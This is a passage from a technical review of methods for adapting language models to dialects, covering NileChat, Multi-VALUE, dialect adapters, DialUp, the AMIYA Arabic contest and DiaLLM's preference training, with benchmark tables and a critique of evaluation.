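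| NileChat 3B | Egyptian reading comprehension | 51.3 | 72.7 |
| NileChat 3B | Moroccan reading comprehension | 41.4 | 70.3 |

These gains are much larger than those in Québec, but they include the effects of every step that followed continued pretraining. Some of the tests may also favour the adapted models. Claude translated most of the Egyptian tests for Nile-Chat and much of its instruction data, and Command R+ similarly translated NileChat's Egyptian exam questions.

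The evidence about the pretraining stage itself is better for NileChat, because El Mekki and colleagues measured its performance throughout training. Scores on reading comprehension and translation rose sharply during the first 10 billion tokens, then slowly, and levelled off at around 60 billion. The Québec runs used 30 million tokens, less than 1 per cent of the amount that produced NileChat's early gains.

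NileChat may have improved so much partly because its starting model was weak in both dialects. Gemma 3 12B, a general model four times its size with no dialect training, still did better on the Egyptian exam questions, scoring 61.2 per cent. The translated texts were also not very dialectal. On the 0-to-1 scale, the educational texts averaged 0.45 in Egyptian and 0.32 in Moroccan, because scientific terms often have no dialect equivalent.

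A model built for one country's dialect can still favour some of that country's speakers. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi, the second most spoken dialect in Egypt. The researchers took sentences from a Sa'idi collection, usually changed one feature in each to its Cairene form, and checked which version five models assigned a higher probability. Only the 4-billion-parameter Nile-Chat preferred Egyptian to Modern Standard Arabic, which suggests that its training had the intended effect. But it preferred the Cairene version about 80 per cent of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was Sa'idi.

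Nile-Chat's exam results differed much less. With one feature changed, it scored 0.5 to 1.7 points lower in Sa'idi than in Cairene. But many individual answers changed. On one exam, 32 per cent of its correct answers in Cairene became wrong in Sa'idi, and 31 per cent changed in the opposite direction. So the model's answers were sensitive to small changes in wording, whichever dialect the changes favoured.

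### When it is worth the cost

NileChat, a model with 3 billion parameters, took about 7,400 processor-hours: 1,096 hours on four processors to produce the text, then 750 hours on four processors to train. Skiredj, Azhari and colleagues (2025), in *GemMaroc*, skipped continued pretraining and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model for Moroccan Arabic in 48 processor-hours, not counting the translation of its training examples.

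Fine-tuning on instructions raised scores on the same Moroccan exam questions about as much as NileChat's continued pretraining did. Skiredj and colleagues raised Gemma 3 4B from 32.8 to 42.7 per cent with about 5,000 instructions, and to 47.5 with a larger set. NileChat went from 44.4 to 57.4. The 9-billion-parameter model from *Atlas-Chat* (2024), also fine-tuned on instructions, scored 58.8 in El Mekki and colleagues' tests, slightly more than NileChat, which has a third as many parameters.

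Continued pretraining is therefore worth considering when a model does badly in a variety and a stronger model is not an option, for instance because the system must run on a small device or keep government data in the country. It also needs plenty of suitable text. It suits Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, because existing models did poorly on it and Shang and colleagues could produce hundreds of millions of words. There is less reason to use it for Québec idioms, since larger general models already know most of them.

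A sensible first step is to test the model on the variety before any further training, since this takes very little effort and may show that no training is necessary. The next step is a short run on each kind of text, with some replay, evaluated with separate tests of the dialect and the standard rather than with perplexity or an average. If the model already understands the dialect and only replies in the wrong variety, it is more efficient to start with examples of good replies than with more raw text.

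## Fine-tuning, adapters and preference training for dialect

Fine-tuning requires example inputs paired with good outputs, and few dialects have them. A developer can pay speakers to write examples or have a strong model translate them, as the teams behind the Egyptian and Moroccan models did. For English, it is cheaper to convert standard examples with a rule-based program, because linguists have described the grammar of English dialects in enough detail to write the rules.

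### Converting standard English by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE, a linguistic database. The rules cover 50 varieties of English, from Appalachian to Tanzanian.

One rule produces the passive that Singaporeans form with "give". To convert "The boy was scolded by his teacher", the program analyses the grammar to find the subject (the boy), the main verb (scolded) and the person who did the scolding (his teacher). It keeps the subject, inserts "give", puts the teacher next and ends with the main verb in its basic form. The result, "The boy give his teacher scold", means the same thing. Other rules are simpler, such as one that drops object pronouns, as Indian English sometimes does, so that "I got it from the store" becomes "I got from the store".

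To convert a text, the program applies a dialect's rules one after another. The probability of using a feature depends on its eWAVE rating for how common it is, and is the same as in DialectLLM. Because the rules do not change the meaning, each example's original answer still fits, and a developer can convert an entire training set without writing new answers.

Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects check 19,000 converted sentences. Of the 92 conversion rules with enough judgements, 55 made no errors and the worst was right more than 81 per cent of the time. But errors add up, so if each rule is right 95 per cent of the time, a sentence that goes through eight of them is right only 66 per cent of the time. Speakers accepted 82.7 per cent of the converted questions in Chicano English, which differs little from standard American English, and 66.1 per cent of those in Indian English,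 which has many more features. One question they checked had been converted from "What was it called?" to "What-all have been it called?"

To see whether such text is useful for training, the researchers used CoQA, in which a model answers a series of linked questions about a passage. They converted only the questions, since a person may ask in dialect about a document in standard English. They then trained RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, on different versions of the questions:

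| Training questions | Tested in standard English | Singaporean | Indian | Urban African American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 81.8 | 68.8 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| The tested variety | 81.8 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| A mixture of features from all the dialects | 80.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

Training on the tested variety removed most of the drop in score. Training on the mixture did nearly as well but lowered the standard English score by 1.2 points. Training on one dialect did not always help with another, and training on Indian English questions lowered the Singaporean score slightly, from 68.8 to 67.2.

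The same rules produced the training and test questions, so the model may partly have learned the rules. On Indian English questions that speakers had corrected, the training raised the score from 77.7 to 80.5. That 2.8-point gain is smaller than the 4.2-point gain in the table, but it is better evidence of the improvement a real speaker would notice.

The rules also don't change vocabulary, so a model trained on them may learn the Singaporean passive but not the meaning of *kopi po*.

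### Adapters that bring dialect closer to the standard

A developer with ten tasks and five dialects would need fifty rounds of such training. Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, tried to manage with one adapter per dialect. They converted 1,000 standard sentences with Multi-VALUE and trained the adapter to reduce the distance

*L* = ‖*h*(standard) − *h*(dialect)‖,

where *h* is the list of numbers with which the model summarises a sentence. The standard summary stays fixed, so training can only move the dialect one towards it. A second term, which mattered much less, penalises the adapter when another network can tell the two versions apart. The developer then combines this adapter with one that the model already has for a particular task, such as judging sentiment, and that has seen only standard English. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics card.

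RoBERTa averaged 83.5 on seven GLUE language-understanding tests in standard English and 74.7 in rule-generated African American English. The dialect adapter raised the African American English score to 77.5. It added 3.9 points in Singaporean English, but only 0.4 in Nigerian English and 0.3 in Indian English. Separate adapters trained on dialect examples of each task did better, scoring 80.8 in African American English.

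Most of the larger gains came from one test, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. In African American English, the score on that test rose from 14.1 to 29.5, while scores on the other six rose by less than a point on average. The test is also an odd one to give in dialect, because its correct answers come from the Standard English originals.

Two later methods reduce the need for a separate adapter per dialect. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) introduces HyperLoRA, which uses a small extra network to generate the weights of a LoRA adapter from an expert description of a dialect's features. This improved scores on five dialects absent from the network's training data and added less than 0.5 per cent to the model's size. *DADA* (2023) instead trains nearly 200 adapters, one for each grammatical feature, and combines them as the input requires. In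 principle, this suits speakers better, since nobody uses every feature of a dialect all the time.

These researchers worked mainly with models that label text. LoRDD, a 2025 method that *DiaLLM* describes, used text-generating models, the kind behind chatbots, but only to predict the target word in conversations from a guessing game. A 2026 follow-up combined LoRA with a mixture of experts, in which a model draws on several specialised parts, and again applied the method to classification.

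None of these methods teaches a model to write dialect. An adapter like Held and colleagues' could even make that harder in a chatbot, because it in effect normalises a dialect message inside the model, making it more like standard text, which may remove the cue for replying in the same variety.

### Inventing dialects, and swapping words

Rules like Multi-VALUE's exist only for dialects that linguists have described. Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *DialUp!*, avoided this limit by inventing dialects. They started with 100,000 sentences in a widely supported language, each with an English translation. Their program randomly picks sounds, word endings and *function words*, such as prepositions and pronouns, and replaces each with a plausible alternative throughout the invented dialect. The Italian *Paul accetta con riluttanza* ("Paul accepts reluctantly") becomes *Paul acceddu gen riluttanza*.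 The English translation stays the same, so fine-tuning teaches the model to translate the altered sentences.

In one version of the training, every invented dialect is about equally far from the standard. Each function word has a 50 per cent chance of changing, each ending a 30 per cent chance and each sound a 5 per cent chance. In the other version, the dialects are at ten different distances from the standard.

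DialUp also includes a method that changes the input instead of the model. Just before translation, a program uses a bilingual word list to replace dialect words with standard ones. This requires no training, so it also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot fine-tune. But it needs a word list for the dialect, whereas training on invented dialects needs no dialect data.

Bafna and colleagues tested both approaches on translation into English from 49 languages and dialects in six groups. The table covers those that the translation model M2M-100 originally handled badly, with BLEU scores below 25. It shows the average starting score and the change in points:

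| Group and its standard language | Start | Training on invented dialects | Swapping function words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance (Italian) | 9.6 | +11.5 | +8.0 | +14.1 |
| Indic (Hindi) | 12.6 | +5.0 | +12.0 | +13.0 |
| French-related creoles (Haitian) | 5.9 | +2.7 | +3.7 | +4.6 |
| Turkic (Turkish) | 5.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Austronesian (Indonesian) | 10.8 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +1.1 |
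| Arabic (MSA) | 20.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

"Both" is sometimes lower because the training column uses invented dialects at a single distance, while the last column uses the ten distances. For the creoles, the two columns that involve swapping cover only the three that have word lists.

Random changes to letters and words added only 0.4 points on average, compared with 4.1 for plausible changes. Srivastava and Chiang did improve the classification of requests in German dialects with random misspellings, but recognising what a request is about takes less precision than translating it.

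Swapping function words worked better than swapping *content words*, such as nouns and verbs. In Arabic, swapping content words lowered the score by 2.2 points. A dialect's nouns often resemble the standard ones, so a model can infer their meaning, while short function words change quickly and can become unlike the standard ones. A wrong entry in the word list does more harm when the model would have handled the original word correctly.

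Swapping also lowered scores for languages that the model already translated well, including French and Spanish. With Aya-23, a multilingual chat model from Cohere, swapping lowered scores for the creoles by 3.3 points, while training on invented dialects raised scores for every group by 0.4 to 7.9 points. Neither method helped much with varieties very close to the standard, such as Saudi Arabic, or very distant from it, such as Samoan.

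Many of these varieties, such as Sicilian, are separate languages. The Arabic row is the closest to a dialect gap within one language, and its gains are small, at most 1.3 points. The Indic results are more encouraging because they include dialects close to Hindi, such as Chhattisgarhi, which gained 13.7 points from swapping. However, the researchers made some of the word lists from the collection that supplied the test sentences, so those lists probably suit the test better than a printed dictionary would.

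### Arabic models in the AMIYA contest

DialUp's translations into English test only understanding. The AMIYA shared task, the contest that Robinson and colleagues organised, also required models to write dialect.

Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, adapted Jais-2, an 8-billion-parameter Arabic model, to Moroccan, Syrian and Saudi Arabic. For each dialect, they trained one LoRA adapter on raw dialect sentences and another on translations between the dialect and English. They then merged the two with TIES, a method that discards small weight changes and, where the adapters change a weight in opposite directions, keeps the larger change.

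They then tried *minimum Bayes risk decoding*. Normally a model writes one reply. With this method it writes several, and a program compares each reply *y* with all *N* of them using some measure of similarity *u*:

score(*y*) = (1/*N*) Σ *u*(*y*, *y*′).

The reply most like the others gets the highest score and is chosen, on the assumption that an odd reply is more likely to be a mistake. Alali and Issam's final system instead generates 20 replies, scores each one separately with ADI2, and picks the highest. ADI2 measures whether a text is dialectal and from the right country.

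The table shows their results for Moroccan. The measure chrF++ counts the sequences of letters that a translation shares with a reference:

| System | Dialect score (ADI2) | Translation score (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-2 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Adapter trained on raw dialect | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Adapter trained on translations | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Both adapters merged | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Merged, choosing among 20 replies by ADI2 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
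| Merged, choosing among 20 replies by chrF++ | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The model learned to sound Moroccan from raw text and learned what Moroccan sentences mean from translations. Selecting replies by their chrF++ score made them less dialectal than ordinary decoding did. Alali and Issam think this measure favours neutral or standardised Arabic.

The rise in the ADI2 dialect score from 0.38 to 0.51 is weak evidence that the system's Moroccan improved. The system uses the same score to pick the best of 20 replies, so its result would rise even if the scoring were partly noise. A model can also score high on ADI2 and still translate poorly. On Syrian, a small Llama model adapted in the same way scored 0.78 for dialect, far above Jais-2's 0.33, but only 0.14 for translation, against Jais-2's 0.43.

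In the contest, the system had the highest ADI2 of any entry for Syrian and Saudi. Yet human judges rated it lower in those dialects than in Moroccan, both for fluency (2.6 and 2.4, against 3.4) and for following the prompt (1.1 in both, against 2.0). It scored 0.03 on translation from Saudi into English, and about 50 on the same scale for the other two dialects. Its training data had only 1,000 Saudi translation pairs, compared with 120,600 Syrian ones. Generating 20 replies also makes the system several times slower.

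The starting model seems to matter as much as the training method. *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (2026) tested several open models and training methods on the task's five Arabic dialects. ALLaM was best for Egyptian, Llama for Moroccan and Palestinian, and Aya for Saudi and Syrian.

Some models need no fine-tuning for the best-represented dialects. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026), people scored 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic by models given only a dialect-specific prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Jais-2 scored 94.6 out of 100 for accuracy and 98.5 for dialect, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.3 and 96.0. EuroLLM-9B was almost as accurate, at 93.0, but scored only 36.4 for dialect, so it is a better candidate for extra training.

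### DiaLLM, from raw text to preference training

*DiaLLM* (2026), which is separate from the benchmark DialectLLM, follows Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B through every stage of adaptation to English dialects. It measures how each stage affected test scores and whether the models' replies became more dialectal.

The first stage is continued pretraining on the International Corpus of English, which contained 19.9 million tokens from 18 varieties after cleaning. Each variety had between 0.4 million tokens (Malaysia) and 1.9 million (Hong Kong). Most of the text is formal or semi-formal, such as legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts.

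The researchers then fine-tuned the models in one of two ways. *Broad* fine-tuning used ordinary example answers in standard English. For *targeted* fine-tuning, they used Multi-VALUE to convert the example answers into Australian, Indian or Northern British English and trained a separate model for each dialect. Some conversions failed, leaving between 11,800 (Australian) and 18,400 (Indian) examples per dialect.

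The last stage was preference training, using three methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) used ready-made pairs in which the Multi-VALUE version was the preferred answer and the standard original was the rejected one. With GRPO and GSPO, the model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward formula scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO weights its updates token by token, while GSPO weights each answer as a whole.

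### What the training cost in general ability

The table shows scores on the broad route for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and for GLUE in standard English. The last column gives the range across the three preference methods:

| Test and model | Original | After continued pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen3 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 73.0–74.2 |
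| Reasoning, Llama | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.6 | 30.7–48.0 |
| Reasoning, Gemma | 48.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 45.4–45.5 |
| GLUE, Qwen3 | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 | 63.6–64.3 |
| GLUE, Llama | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.9–49.5 |
| GLUE, Gemma | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 51.0–52.6 |

Continued pretraining lowered GLUE scores by 6 to 12 points, and no later stage restored any model's original score. The losses on reasoning were less lasting. Qwen3 lost 14 points but ended above its original score. Preference training for dialect is unlikely to have taught it reasoning, so part of the earlier loss may have come from trouble giving answers in the expected form. Llama instead lost 15 points on reasoning with GRPO and 11 with GSPO. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, moved by at most 2.5 points during continued pretraining.

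The benefits also varied by model. After continued pretraining and fine-tuning, Llama's score for classifying text as British, American or general English rose from 38.9 to 59.3, while Gemma's fell from 59.4 to 26.4.

### The reward formula

The reward for GRPO and GSPO combines three scores for an answer:

*R* = 0.8 × *dialect* + 0.1 × *meaning*₁ + 0.1 × *meaning*₂.

The two meaning scores use different programs to measure how close the answer is to the example answer from fine-tuning. The researchers put all three scores on a common scale before adding them. They tried weights of 0.5, 0.66 and 0.8 for dialect, and chose 0.8 because the scores developed most steadily during training at that weight.

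The dialect score comes from a classifier that estimates the probability *p* that each of 135 grammatical and lexical features is present in the answer:

*dialect* = ln(1 + Σ *p*ᵢ).

The targeted route sums over only the features of the target variety, which number 20 for Australian, 30 for Northern British and 38 for Indian English. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of three features and 0 to the rest, the score is ln(1 + 2.7), or 1.31. Because of the logarithm, each further feature adds less to the score.

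But the sum also counts low probabilities. If the classifier gave each of the 38 Indian features a 10 per cent probability, the answer would score ln 4.8, or 1.57, more than the answer with three clear features. Something like this seems to have happened after continued pretraining alone. The models' average scores over all 135 features were then between 2.3 and 2.8, equivalent to roughly 9 to 16 fully certain features per answer, but a separate count using word lists and grammatical analysis found hardly any dialect in the replies.

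### Higher reward, less dialect

That separate count of dialect markers shows which stage of training caused the change. The original models produced almost no Indian English markers, and they still produced almost none after continued pretraining or ordinary fine-tuning. Markers rose sharply after fine-tuning on converted answers, and preference training then only shifted the count up or down. So continued pretraining on 20 million tokens of regional English did not make these models write it, a question the Québec studies had left open. However, each variety supplied fewer than two million tokens, mostly from formal text.

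Benchmark scores barely registered the differences in output. On the targeted route, none of the preference methods changed a model's GLUE score by more than 2.2 points, and no method was consistently best. The replies differed more visibly. The table sets the dialect score that the reward uses, averaged over the three models, beside the number of markers per 1,000 tokens:

| Training on the targeted route | Dialect score in the reward | Markers, Llama | Markers, Qwen3 | Markers, Gemma |
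|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 1.55 | 1.51 | 2.34 | 2.36 |
| With DPO | 1.49 | 1.77 | 2.32 | 1.79 |
| With GRPO | 1.61 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.69 |
| With GSPO | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.44 |

GRPO raised the reward's dialect score the most but produced the fewest dialect markers in Llama and Qwen3. The marker count misses many features because the researchers designed it to avoid false positives, but it does not use the reward's classifier.

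Six people, two for each variety, also compared Llama's replies to 25 casual prompts, such as what makes a good comfort meal, and picked the more dialectal one. The table gives the percentage who chose the first-named version, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on converted answers, against ordinary fine-tuning | 48 | 84 | 87 |
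| Targeted GRPO, against broad GRPO | 34 | 71 | 85 |
| Targeted GRPO, against fine-tuning on converted answers alone | 46 | 55 | 38 |

People noticed the effect of targeting in Indian and Northern British English but not in Australian English. Adding GRPO to fine-tuning brought no consistent gain, and judges comparing the two tended to choose the reply with more contractions, such as "it's", over the one with the higher reward. When judges chose among the three preference methods, GRPO came last for all three varieties. DPO came first for Indian and Northern British English with about half the votes, and GSPO came first for Australian English with 36 per cent.

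The ranking of the three methods is the least secure of these results. In the three-way choice, the two judges for each variety agreed on 24 per cent of the Australian prompts, 12 per cent of the Indian and 40 per cent of the Northern British. Random choices would agree about a third of the time. The marker counts and GRPO's failure to improve on fine-tuning are better reasons than the ranking to doubt the reward.

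### Caricature and the shortage of judges

Training data made by rules can lead a model to produce dialect that nobody speaks. When asked for the best advice it had received, the targeted Northern British version of Qwen3 mentioned decisions that "align with me core values". The possessive "me" is a real northern feature, but it seems out of place in corporate language. The Indian version of Gemma wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". The Australian features that the researchers highlight include "youself", which looks like a by-product of a pronoun rule.

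The choice of features is part of the problem. The linguists who worked on DialectLLM ruled out many of eWAVE's grammar features for an assistant's replies. Multi-VALUE and the reward formula both target eWAVE's features, but eWAVE records which features occur in a variety, not how often one person uses them or whether they would suit a chatbot. In Finch and colleagues' experiment, speakers of African American English often preferred a chatbot that wrote standard English, and adding more rule-generated dialect grammar is unlikely to change their preference.

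Training models for dialect also risks stereotyping. *DiaLLM* warns that the conversion rules may overgeneralise and that models sensitive to dialect could help someone infer a writer's background. Ziems and colleagues require users of Multi-VALUE to sign an agreement that forbids mockery, impersonation and harassment, but this cannot prevent a well-meaning developer from releasing a model that caricatures a dialect.

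Only speakers of a dialect can reliably judge text written in it, and these studies used few of them. Ziems and colleagues had 29 judges for Chicano English but only one each for urban African American English and Black South African English. The six judges of DiaLLM's replies reported being familiar with the variety but were not specialists, and five of them were men. Their agreement on Australian English was close to chance overall.

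Automatic judges often disagreed with people. For Australian English, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose targeted GRPO over broad GRPO in every case, while people chose it 34 per cent of the time. When comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning for Northern British English, people preferred the converted version in 87 per cent of cases. Phi-4 preferred it in 32 per cent, or 60 per cent when given a list of features. A classifier trained to recognise varieties labelled more than 80 per cent of the Northern British replies as Australian. A team with a limited budget would probably learn more by having ten speakers judge one comparison than by adding a fourth preference method that two speakers cannot rank.
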